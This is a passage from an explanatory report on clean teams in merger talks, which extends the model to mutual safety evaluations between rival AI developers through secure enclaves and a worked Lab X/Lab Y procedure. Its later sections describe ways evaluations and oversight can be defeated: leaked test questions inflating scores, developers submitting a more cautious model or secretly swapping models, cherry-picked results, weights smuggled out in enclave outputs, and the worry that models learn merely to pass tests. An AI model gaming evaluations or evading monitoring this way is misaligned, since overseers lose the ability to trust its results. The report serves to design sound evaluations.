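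In 100 such situations, Alder would misuse the prices in ten and win narrowly in eight of those. It would be honest in the other 90 and win narrowly in 18 of those. Birch should therefore raise its estimate of misuse from 10 per cent to 8 out of 26, or about 31 per cent. Birch has good reason to be suspicious, but in a civil lawsuit it would normally have to show that misuse was more likely than not. A second narrow win, if unrelated to the first, would raise the estimate to 64 per cent. These percentages are invented, and Alder's lawyers would dispute them.

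Internal documents are usually better evidence than a pattern of wins, unless the other side has a good alternative explanation. Samsung had the licence terms, and its executive had allegedly recited them to Nokia. But another law firm had written Samsung a report on the Apple–Nokia licence, based on public filings and news articles. Samsung also claimed that Ericsson itself had told Samsung the terms of Ericsson's licence, and nobody from Ericsson denied this. The judge found some of the explanations for the Nokia figure weak individually, but after considering them together, he was not persuaded that Samsung had used the Teece report in either negotiation.

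Martin Marietta also produced an estimate based on public information, but only after it had seen Vulcan's data and decided that a bid made sense. Strine concluded that its advisers were "working backwards" from a number they already wanted. Similarly, an Alder analyst who knows that Birch makes cement for $62 a tonne could choose public figures for fuel, wages and electricity that add up to $62. A convincing independent estimate has to come from people who haven't seen the secret, as in clean-room software engineering.

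Legal privilege can keep the best evidence hidden. Martin Marietta's chief executive declined to answer key questions about the bid, saying the answers would reveal the company's legal advice. In the Samsung case, the judge read more than 20,000 pages in private because Samsung said they were privileged, so Apple and Nokia had to argue for sanctions without seeing most of the evidence. More than a year after the ruling on sanctions, the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Samsung's Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of Magistrate Judge* (2015) upheld an order to give Nokia 92 of the documents, and Apple seven, because Samsung had relied on their contents in its defence.

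An agreement is therefore safer if it bans acts that others can observe. The judge sanctioned Samsung and its lawyers because unauthorised people had received the report, but did not find that anyone had used it in the negotiations.

### When the receiving party is innocent

Suppose Alder was already planning a new kiln when it read that Birch was considering one. The talks fail, and Alder announces its kiln six months later. Birch's managers may believe that Alder stole the idea, and a jury could find the order of events persuasive. A company that studies a competitor's plans therefore risks having its later projects look like copies.

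Courts give defendants some protection by making the accuser prove its case. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned Comet Technologies' $40 million verdict against XP Power, according to Faegre Drinker's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Trade Secret Burden of Proof, Vacates $40M Verdict* (2026). The trial judge had told the jury that XP Power had to prove that others could easily have obtained the alleged secrets by proper means. The appeals court held that federal trade secret law required Comet to prove that others could not easily have done so, and it ordered a new trial.

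In April 2026 the Federal Circuit ruled, in a case about cosmetic implants, that a jury had been wrong to find that two doctors and an investor stole trade secrets and broke a contract. Bloomberg Government's *Penile Implant Trade Secrets Verdict Ditched on Appeal* (2026) reports that only $1 million of the $18.3 million award survived, for the separate offence of counterfeiting. Both cases show that a jury's finding of misuse can be wrong or rest on the wrong legal test, though neither came from merger talks.

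A company that loses a case may not have done everything it was accused of. Zunum presented 19 secrets at trial, and the jury did not find that Boeing had misused eight of them. Zunum had also suggested that two Boeing patents derived from Zunum's work, but the trial court ruled that Boeing's employees were the sole inventors. The Ninth Circuit saw no contradiction between that ruling and the verdict, because Zunum could prove that Boeing had misused Zunum's secrets without proving that Zunum had invented anything in the patents.

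How precisely an accuser must describe its secrets also matters. If Birch can say vaguely that Alder took its "expansion strategy", Alder will struggle to show that it had the same ideas first. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear Zunum's case against Boeing and set clear rules on this (*Zunum Aero, Inc. v. The Boeing Co*, 2025). Lawyers disagreed about whether the court's recent decisions had made the standard clear enough (Bloomberg Government, *Trade Secrets Pleading Remains ‘Amorphous’ After 9th Cir. Cases*, 2025). A strict rule protects defendants from accusations that shift during the lawsuit, but Birch may not know which of its files Alder used until it sees Alder's documents.

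Before Alder opens the data room, it can protect itself by giving its outside lawyers a dated, sealed copy of its own expansion plans. It should also refuse information it doesn't need and keep a list of what each clean team member read. The sealed plans won't help if Alder first thinks of a new kiln after the talks fail. Alder would then need to show that the people who proposed and designed the kiln had never seen Birch's plan or discussed it with anyone who had.

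## Studies that measure leaks through advisers and internal barriers

Investigations and lawsuits reveal only the leaks that somebody noticed. Economists have looked for unnoticed leaks in banking, where leaked secrets can affect trades that regulators record. A large bank may lend to a company or advise it on a merger while another part of the bank trades the company's shares. A firewall, which bankers often call an ethical wall, should keep the company's secrets from the traders. If it works, the traders should do no better with the shares of the bank's clients than with other shares.

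Researchers can't see who told whom, so they test that prediction. They take news that moved a share price, such as a profit warning, and look at trading in the weeks before the announcement. They compare banks that worked for the company with banks that didn't, because all of them may have seen the news coming. They also compare each bank's trades in its clients' shares with its other trades, because the bank may simply have good traders.

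### German banks that trade in their borrowers' shares

*Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023, revised July 2026) combines two confidential German databases, one of bank loans and one of every trade by every bank with a German licence. It covers 47 banks, 618 listed companies and 39,994 pieces of company news from 2012 to 2017. EU law lets a bank trade in a borrower's shares for its own profit while its loan officers hold inside information, as long as a firewall keeps that information from the traders.

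A trade counted as suspicious if the bank bought before good news and sold afterwards, or sold before bad news and bought afterwards. Buying and selling at random would produce this pattern in 25 per cent of cases. For surprise announcements that moved the price by more than 2 per cent, the rate was 25.8 per cent among banks without a major loan to the company and about 6 percentage points higher among its main lenders. The main lenders' extra trading profit, across all trades and not only those around news, was roughly €400,000 per borrower each quarter.

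Haselmann and colleagues found that a lending bank's trading advantage existed only during the loan. It was about three times as large in the quarter after the bank granted a new loan, when the borrower would recently have explained its finances and plans. This timing suggests that the advantage came from the lending relationship rather than from general knowledge of the borrower's industry, which a trader would still have after the borrower repaid.

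Their most convincing test used news about two companies, such as a merger, where the bank was a main lender to only one. Before the joint news, the bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to make a suspicious trade in the other company's shares. It was no more likely to do so before that company's other announcements, so general expertise can't easily explain the result.

The banks also seem to have hidden what they were doing. They built suspicious positions through many small trades, and they showed no advantage before news that moved the price by more than 10 per cent. Nearly all the insider trading prosecutions that the German regulator disclosed in those years involved price moves above that level, so a study of the prosecutions alone would have missed the banks' suspicious trades.

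The 6-point difference is an average, so it doesn't show how often information leaked. The banks might have had a slight advantage before every announcement, or they might have known nothing before nine in ten announcements and traded in the right direction almost 90 per cent of the time before the rest. Five large banks accounted for 83 per cent of the lending relationships, although leaving out any single bank did not change the result.

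### When a decision gives the secret away

Confidential information can cross a firewall even if nobody discloses it. Suppose a trader has bet that a borrower's shares will fall, and the bank's loan officers learn that another company is about to offer a high price for the borrower. The bank's risk managers have to know about both the loan and the bet, because regulators require them to watch the whole bank's exposure. If they tell the trader to reduce the bet, the trader can guess that good news is coming.

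Haselmann and colleagues found trading that fits this explanation. Main lenders that had bet against a borrower tended to close the bet before good news, and those that owned its shares tended to sell before bad news. A phone call from a loan officer could have produced the same pattern, so this doesn't prove that risk managers were the source.

This possibility matters for any firewall that exempts senior people, as Broadcom's did for several executives. Clean teams can have the same problem. If Alder's treasurer reads about Birch's possible new kiln and then objects to Alder's expansion budget without giving a reason, colleagues may work out why.

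### Why other researchers found little

Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, used trading records from individual brokers to look for a different kind of leak, from investment banks to their clients. They tested in several ways whether clients profited from what a bank learned by advising on takeovers, selling new shares or lending, and found little evidence of it. They concluded that big investors are reluctant to use inside information "in traceable manners".

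The explanation that the trades were well hidden could be used to dismiss any study that finds nothing, so it is more credible if researchers look somewhere less obvious and find them. Lowry, Rossi and Zhu (2019), in *Informed Trading by Advisor Banks*, looked at options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price for a limited time. Suppose a share costs €50 and an investor pays €1 for the right to buy it at €55. If a takeover offer lifts the share to €65, the option is worth €10, ten times what the investor paid. Buying the share would have earned 30 per cent.

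Lowry and colleagues found significant evidence that banks advising on mergers traded in their clients' options before the announcement, but no evidence that they traded in the clients' shares. This could explain why earlier researchers, who mostly studied shares, got mixed results. But researchers who search several markets are more likely to find a pattern in one by chance, so the result would be more convincing if others repeated it with new data.

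Advisers may also pass information to another bank. In *Strategic Communication among Banks*, Bittner, Fecht and colleagues (2024) studied trading by 37 German banks around 3,052 takeovers in 53 countries between 2010 and 2016. They measured how often each bank had recently made joint loans with the takeover's advisers, as a sign of how often the bank and the advisers talked.

Banks with close ties to the target's adviser bought more of the target's shares in the 30 days before the announcement. A bank whose ties were one standard deviation closer bought about 54 per cent more. Close ties to the buyer's adviser made no difference. The target's advisers did not buy the shares, so an inspector who checked only their trading accounts would have missed these purchases.

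The four studies looked for leaks in different places:

| Study | Who might have used the secret | Where the researchers looked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin and colleagues | Clients of the investment bank | United States, 1997–2002 | Little sign of it |
| Lowry and colleagues | The adviser's own bank | Clients' options and shares before mergers | Yes for options, no for shares |
| Bittner and colleagues | Other banks that lent alongside the adviser | Target and buyer shares before takeovers, 2010–2016 | Yes for target shares, if the ties were to the target's adviser |
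| Haselmann and colleagues | The lender's own traders | Shares of German companies, 2012–2017 | Yes, mainly before surprise news |

These results are compatible. A client who places a large order for shares through the adviser's own brokers leaves an obvious trail, unlike a bank that hears about a deal from a regular lending partner. The studies also cover different countries and periods, so some of the differences may be unrelated to concealment. The two German studies are stronger evidence than the American option study, because their results held up under many more checks against other explanations. Still, all the authors inferred leaks from trades, and none observed anyone passing on a secret.

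### Who gains from a leak

The target's adviser has a motive to leak that the buyer's adviser lacks. If other banks buy the target's shares early, the price rises, and the buyer may have to offer more. Bittner and colleagues found that buyers did pay more in such deals and that the deals were no more likely to fail, so the leaks helped the adviser's client at the buyer's expense.

Brokers also seem to keep some secrets better than others. Di Maggio, Franzoni and colleagues (2017), in *The Relevance of Broker Networks for Information Diffusion in the Stock Market*, found that a broker's clients imitated the trades of well-informed fund managers who used the same broker, unless the manager belonged to the broker's own group. Perhaps brokers are more careful when a leak would cost their own group money.

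Fear of punishment may also help prevent leaks. Betzer, Gider and Limbach (2022), in *Do Financial Advisors Matter for M&A Pre-Announcement Returns?*, found that the rise in a target's share price shortly before a bid varied with the adviser involved, and that these differences persisted. The rises seemed to shrink after American regulators brought insider trading cases against an adviser's senior staff. Rumours and newspaper stories also move share prices, so the rise is only a rough guide to leaks. Still, a company choosing an adviser has reason to ask about the adviser's record as well as its rules.

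*Hiring merger-counterparty's prior bank as M&A advisor* (2013) examines a risk closer to Birch's concern, that an adviser will use what it learned from a former client. It reports that buyers who hired the target's former bank paid less for the target and kept more of the gains from the merger. The banks may have known something useful about their former clients. But companies hired each other's former banks more often in friendly deals, where the price might have been lower anyway. Birch would still be sensible to refuse if its former accountants offered to join Alder's clean team.

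### How much companies trust the barriers

In 1987 Citicorp asked its investment bank, First Boston, to withdraw from a group of banks selling securities for a Citicorp competitor. First Boston denied having a conflict of interest. *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets* (Asker and Ljungqvist, 2008) cites the episode as an example of a common worry and tries to measure how common that worry is. An earlier draft of the paper covered 5,272 share sales and 12,453 bond sales by large American companies between 1975 and 2003.

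Investment banks rarely handled share sales for more than one of an industry's largest companies. Asker and Ljungqvist tested whether the companies were choosing this by studying bank mergers that left a company sharing a bank with another large firm in its industry. After such a merger, the company's chance of switching banks rose by around 30 percentage points. But only 12 of 202 bank mergers created such overlaps among large clients selling shares, and only 19 among those selling bonds.

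A company might also switch banks because it fears that the bank will be too busy or will help the other client to buy it. The researchers separated these worries from the fear of leaks by studying industries that governments had deregulated. Two electricity companies with separate regional monopolies could have both of these worries but have little reason to hide their plans from each other. Large companies began avoiding shared banks only when deregulation made them competitors. A company selling shares was about 55 per cent less likely to choose a bank that posed a risk of leaks than one that did not.

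Chang, Shekhar and colleagues (2007) studied 856 American merger deals from 1995 to 2004 and found that large companies avoided sharing merger advisers with their competitors when valuable information was at risk.

This doesn't show that the banks leaked, because the companies may have been too suspicious and avoided banks that never did. But they were willing to pay for their caution. Asker and Ljungqvist found that banks charged higher fees as competition between their clients increased, probably because each company then had fewer acceptable banks to choose from. In the published version (2010), they also found that the wish to avoid sharing a bank had a substantial effect on how much companies invested.

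This could be a problem for a clean team in a region with only five cement producers. If the other four each have their own regular accountants and economists, Alder may have to choose between advisers who know cement and advisers whom Birch trusts.

### Can these results be applied to clean teams?

None of these studies covers clean teams, so the bank results, though useful, are not estimates of how often clean teams leak.

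A trader who learns about a takeover can make money within days, and the trade leaves a record with a date, price and quantity. If Alder's sales director hears that Birch can't go below $70 a tonne, the benefit may come eight months later, in a bid $1 lower than Alder would otherwise have made, and there will be no record of the higher bid.

In some ways a clean team should be safer than a bank's firewall. It has a few named members, it lasts for months instead of decades, and its members usually can't profit personally from a secret. But the German banks appear to have used private information even though bank traders know that insider trading is illegal and that a regulator receives a record of every trade. A clean team member who drops a hint has probably broken a contract, but no authority routinely checks for such hints.

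The German results also make it harder to rely on assurances from inside a company, such as the UnitedHealth executives' testimony. A senior manager at one of the German banks might honestly have denied knowing of any leak, because researchers found the pattern only by comparing thousands of trades across many banks.

The same method would be hard to apply to companies whose merger talks had failed, because there would be too few bids. A researcher would compare Alder's success rate against Birch before and after the talks, and check whether its success rate against the other producers had changed by as much. Suppose a leak raised Alder's success rate against Birch from 26 to 32 per cent, about the same increase as in the German study. By the usual statistical standards, the researcher would need about 900 bids from before the talks and 900 from after them to have a good chance of detecting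 the change. If the two companies competed for 30 contracts a year, collecting the later bids would take 30 years, and Birch's data would be out of date long before then.

A competition authority could get round this by collecting bids from hundreds of failed mergers. It would also need to know which companies had used clean teams. Companies probably used them most in the deals where a leak would do the most damage, and unless the authority adjusted for that, clean teams could look useless or even harmful.

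## How far the clean team model fits evaluations between rival AI developers

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tested each other's AI models for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, and did so without a clean team. OpenAI (2025) explains that each company ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and each published its findings. OpenAI sent its questions to Claude through a public API, the connection that outside programmers use. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

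OpenAI therefore saw Claude's answers, and often the reasoning Claude wrote before answering. It didn't receive Claude's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which someone would need to run a copy. OpenAI sent its questions to Anthropic's systems and later published some of them. Since neither company tested an unreleased model, a clean team would have had little to protect.

OpenAI and Anthropic each published unfavourable results about the other's models. OpenAI reported that Claude refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in tests of whether models make things up. Anthropic's tests found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than OpenAI's o3 model to help with misuse such as making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

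But a competitor's tests may not be equally hard for both companies' models. People working for OpenAI had found some of the test conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude word for word. Claude did better than o3 on them, as OpenAI expected, because they targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

The two companies also exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its other members are Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to its executive director, Meserole (2026). The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* summarises a March 2025 agreement that lets members tell each other about flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members have shared information about security weaknesses and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts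 that get round a model's safeguards, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

Sharing is voluntary, so a member can keep quiet about an embarrassing flaw. The public gets only general descriptions of what members exchange. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, points out that the full agreement isn't public either. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the Forum would enforce it.

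### An evaluator between the companies

The closest existing parallel to a clean team is METR's work for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies dealt with METR, so none had to show its files to another. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had withheld information important to the report's conclusions.

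METR's later work with Anthropic shows why it matters who controls publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. However, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of its public report and that readers therefore could not check.

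In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team nearly the same access as an employee, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants evaluators who own none of its shares and don't depend on it financially, and Birch would want to know the same things about a retired plant manager. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received the access, along with company computers and workspace, and that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis.

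Anthropic could still remove non-public facts. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR used that freedom in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

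In a merger, Alder's board appoints the team whose report it will read, and it can send the team back to the data room with more questions. Anthropic, the company under examination, chose METR as the evaluator and decided which evidence readers would see. Readers such as governments, customers and competitors can't send METR back with more questions.

### What merging companies can rely on

A clean team agreement between Alder and Birch also depends on conditions that neither company created. Two AI developers can rely on some of these conditions, but rival states can rely on very few.

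| Condition | Two companies in one country | Companies in different countries | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want to complete the exchange | Often, if each tests the other | Less often, as they may answer to different governments | Only if both fear the same accident |
| Both accept a court | Yes | Partly; orders are harder to enforce abroad | No |
| Advisers have reputations to lose | Yes, but there are few of them | Yes, if neither government can pressure them | Doubtful |
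| An authority can demand documents | Yes, if it has grounds to investigate | Each authority mainly reaches its own side | No |
| Secrets lose value with age | Commercially, quite fast | The same | More slowly, if they have military uses |
| Money can repair the harm | For a leaked test, largely; for copied weights, no | The same, if the winner can collect | No |

Alder and Birch's owners both gain from their deal, since Alder gets the kilns and the owners get paid. A developer that lets a competitor test its model gains less than they do. It earns some trust if the result is good, but its competitor can announce a bad result. When two developers test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, each has a reason to be fair. Two states might both fear losing control of an AI system, but a state that expects a military advantage from its model would also gain if its rival wrongly believed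 the model was harmless.

A Delaware court blocked Martin Marietta's bid for Vulcan for four months, and an American court could similarly order one American developer to stop using another's secrets. An American and a Chinese developer could name a court or arbitrator in their contract, but neither could be sure of obtaining a search of the other's computers. No court can force a major power to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

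The advisers also need good security, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models, and that in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

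Outsiders know what the oil companies and Altice did because authorities could demand their documents. Developers who test each other's models normally have no merger review to pass, so authorities have less occasion to demand theirs. When a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment, the company refused to supply the missing material. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A competition authority investigating a merger could normally have required the company to hand the material over.

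AI secrets seem to lose commercial value faster than Birch's kiln costs, because better models appear every few months. A twelve-month cooling-off period like the one in the Intertek agreement might therefore protect most research plans. But few good researchers would agree to stay away from the newest work for a year.

### A leaked test and copied weights

Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions, and a model answers 60 per cent of them safely. If 200 of the questions leak into the model's training data and it learns safe answers to all of them, it will pass those 200 and 180 (60 per cent) of the other 300. Its score rises to 76 per cent, although it is no safer on questions it hasn't seen.

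Such leaks are common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. An evaluator that knows about a leak can write 200 new questions and charge the developer for them. If it doesn't know, a government might allow a dangerous model based on the 76 per cent, and paying for new questions would not undo that decision.

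Copied weights are worse, because a thief can run the model without having paid to develop it and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The copy will lose commercial value as better models appear, but it can still help someone carry out a cyberattack. The victims may have no connection with either developer, so no contract between the two would compensate them. Deleting one copy also does little good when nobody knows how many others exist. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights just to keep its own test secret.

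A competitor can also use a model's answers to train a smaller model, which is called distillation. According to The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*, this can reproduce 80 to 90 per cent of a leading model's performance with much less computing power. Since April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the Frontier Model Forum to share ways of detecting it. A safety test with 500 questions would produce far too few answers for distillation, but if a test needs millions, the model's owner has reason to ask who will keep them.

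### What a secure enclave can replace

Weights and test questions would be safer if nobody on the other side read them, not even a clean team. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. When an evaluator uses a developer's API, for instance, the developer receives every question in readable form.

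A secure enclave is protected computer hardware that runs agreed code while keeping the data unreadable, even to whoever operates the machine. Alder and Birch could use one to find out which of them pays less for coal without revealing either price. An AI evaluation would work in much the same way:

1. The enclave's chip encrypts everything in its memory, using a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops.
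2. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of all the software it is running and signs it with a secret key that comes from the manufacturer's hardware. Changing the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The developer and the evaluator each compare the fingerprint with that of software they trust. If it matches, they send in the weights and the questions.
4. Once both have approved the test code, the enclave runs it, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

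With an enclave, the developers don't have to trust people to handle the raw data. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company running the machine would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to read the secrets. The enclave also avoids the problem that worried the judges in the Exxon case, because it keeps nothing after it shuts down. The encryption slows the computation by less than 5 per cent.

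### Two trials

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, which OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, carried out in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute. The trial involved no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the data, running the code and returning the results took 71 seconds. The researcher could see the model's whole internal design, which a developer would normally want to hide.

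The second trial used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that outside evaluators had tested a Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. One evaluator, the non-profit AVERI, used questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from a reserve kept by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the model's responses.

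This trial still required a lot of trust in Google. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and rewriting it with public software would have taken too much work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all of it. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what software was running. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of that software to check its fingerprint. The 2024 trial, by contrast, ran on Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither side.

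These gaps might have let Google steal the questions if it had wanted to. The trial protected better against accidents, such as a test question ending up in an ordinary log file and later in training data. That may be enough for two companies that trust each other's intentions, but it would not be enough for rival states.

The model was also small enough for a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 of these chips to hold it. Connecting the chips creates new risks, because the timing of messages between them can reveal something about the model's design. Trask and colleagues describe how the second trial worked but not how the model scored, so the trial is better evidence that two organisations can run such a test than that they can learn anything useful from it.

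### What people still have to decide

A competitor that chooses the test might pick questions that its own model handles well, and running them in an enclave wouldn't prevent this. The developer being tested could also submit a more cautious model than the one it sells. A fingerprint of the weights can show which model was tested, but someone still has to check that customers are using the same one. Tests in which a model browses the internet are harder to run in an enclave, because the enclave's software has to block most outside connections. The evaluator would need to build a convincing imitation of the internet inside it.

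Someone also has to approve the code. If both sides approve a program that hides a few of the model's weights in each result, the enclave will release them. The reviewers do much the same job as the lawyers who check a clean team's reports, but they also have to understand software.

Either side may want to hide parts of its code from these reviewers. OpenMined's software can check that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google's proprietary code had partly prevented this check. Trask and colleagues think that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power, are now the main bottleneck. The American standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and hopes to use the results in voluntary standards.

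Finally, somebody has to judge what the results mean. An accountant can usually tell whether Birch makes money, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She adds that a developer's training may simply have taught its models to do well on the tests. For these reasons, she worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. This is a strong objection to using a score from a sealed test as proof of safety. It is weaker when the test finds a specific fault, such as a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, because people can recognize that as bad without a complete science of AI risk.

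An enclave also can't prevent selective publication. Singh and colleagues, whom Trask and colleagues cite, found that one developer tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published only the best score. The parties can agree in advance who will receive an enclave's results, but the contract has to settle who may publish them and whether a developer can try again without disclosing it.

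### Does competition law stand in the way?

Some people in the industry see competition law as an obstacle, mainly because it is unclear. The Frontier Model Forum spent a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what members could share, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, though security and contracts would have taken some of that time anyway. In a later brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing. The gap in American guidelines and the private lawsuit against four AI companies also give reason for caution to developers' lawyers, who may therefore block a test that a court would have allowed.

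The opposing view is that the law already allows enough sharing. A finding that a model gives out drug recipes wouldn't help anyone set prices, so an American court applying the rule of reason would probably see little harm in sharing it. The American policy on cyber threat information, which is still in force, probably covers some of what the Forum's members exchange. OpenAI and Anthropic published their results openly, and no authority seems to have objected. A special exemption could also protect companies that used safety as an excuse to compete less.

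The second view is more convincing for safety tests of released models, but unreleased models are a harder case. If a developer learns in March that a competitor's model, due in May, is worse at programming than its own, it may cancel a planned price cut. Customers would then pay more, even though both companies only wanted to test for safety. A clean team or an enclave could reduce this risk by keeping the launch date and programming scores from anyone who sets prices.

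Neither would protect an agreement about what to do with the results, such as a promise that neither company will release a model until both have passed. Similarly, developers can probably defend telling each other how to spot copying by distillation, but if they agree to cut off the same suspected customer, that customer could accuse them of a boycott.

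## A worked evaluation between two rival AI developers

Lab X has trained a model that it hasn't released. Its competitor, Lab Y, has written 400 secret questions to test whether a model knows enough to help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. Lab X won't share the model's weights, and Lab Y won't share the questions because Lab X could then train the model to do well on them. Both want a result that the other side couldn't have rigged.

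The two labs and the procedure below are invented. The procedure applies the steps of a clean team agreement to a model and a test. This section compares two versions of it, one that relies only on people and one that uses a secure enclave. Correct answers on this test are a bad sign, so the labs agree that a model passes if it gets fewer than 240 questions right.

### Sorting the secrets and choosing the team

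The labs have more to protect than the weights and the questions.

| Secret | Owner | Who sees it with people alone | Who sees it with an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Lab X | Nobody outside Lab X, though the team uses the model | Nobody outside Lab X |
| Questions and answer key | Lab Y | The joint team | Nobody outside Lab Y, unless someone has to check a grade |
| The model's answers | Lab X | The joint team | Nobody, with the same exception |
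| Launch date and planned price | Lab X | Nobody outside Lab X | Nobody outside Lab X |

The model's answers are themselves sensitive, which is easy to overlook. Trask and colleagues report that in the Google DeepMind trial, staff of the evaluator AVERI decrypted and judged the model's answers. That did little harm because AVERI doesn't sell models. If Lab Y's staff did the same, they would get 400 samples of a competitor's unreleased work and could judge how well the model reasons about chemistry in general.

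For the human-only version, each lab nominates a weapons specialist, whom the other lab may refuse, and the labs choose a chair together. None of the three may train models or take part in product decisions, and all accept a cooling-off period afterwards. An enclave reduces how much these people need to read, but the labs also need software reviewers, who can be ordinary employees if the code contains no secrets. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) explains that in the 2024 trial with the UK's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic could read the code that fed questions to the model, but not the questions.

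### Fixing the question and the report

The labs might ask whether the model, with its safeguards off and no internet access, answers fewer than 240 of the 400 questions correctly on the first attempt. Asking whether the model is safe would be too vague to test. They also have to decide how to treat refusals. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, Lab X could submit a version that refuses everything, scores zero and passes. To prevent this, the labs could require a version without refusal training and cancel any run with more than 20 refusals.

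Lab Y must not be able to swap in easier or harder questions later. If people run the evaluation without an enclave, Lab Y gives the chair a sealed copy of the questions. If an enclave runs it, Lab Y can send a cryptographic commitment, which *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on private testing, compares to a locked box. The commitment hides the questions, but Lab Y can't change them after sending it. The enclave then checks that the questions it is using match the commitment. Since neither lab can see the other's files, they can exchange a mock model and fake questions to make sure their programs work together.

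The report gives the date, the fingerprints of the model and the test, any technical faults, and a pass or fail result. It also gives the number of earlier attempts, so Lab X can't present its fifth try as its first. Both labs receive the report at the same time, so neither can hide it from the other.

### Is it the right model?

If the evaluation relies on people alone, the team watches Lab X load the weights and calculate their fingerprint, but it has to trust the computer that displays the result. An enclave can calculate the fingerprint itself and include it in the signed report.

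It is harder to check that Lab X later sells the model it submitted. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could advertise one model and secretly use a smaller one from the same family. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the check as a statistical test, in which an auditor compares two sets of answers to judge whether they could come from the same model. The test has a fixed limit on how often an honest provider fails.

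A provider that swaps models only occasionally is harder to catch. If Lab X sent 2 per cent of requests to another model, a sample of 100 answers would contain none from that model about 13 per cent of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also change settings, such as how much randomness they allow, which can make the same model look different. Its method requires the auditor to run the original model, but Lab Y has no copy. The joint team could record answers to harmless questions during the test and compare them with the released product's answers, or an enclave could use the original weights to make the comparison.

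A mismatch wouldn't prove cheating, because developers often keep training a model until launch. The agreement should therefore specify which changes require a new test.

### Running the test and checking the report

In the human-only version, Lab X loads the model onto a rented computer with no network connection, and its engineers leave the room. The team enters the questions, grades the answers and destroys the drives. Lab X must trust the team not to copy the weights, and Lab Y must trust that Lab X hasn't hidden a program that records the questions.

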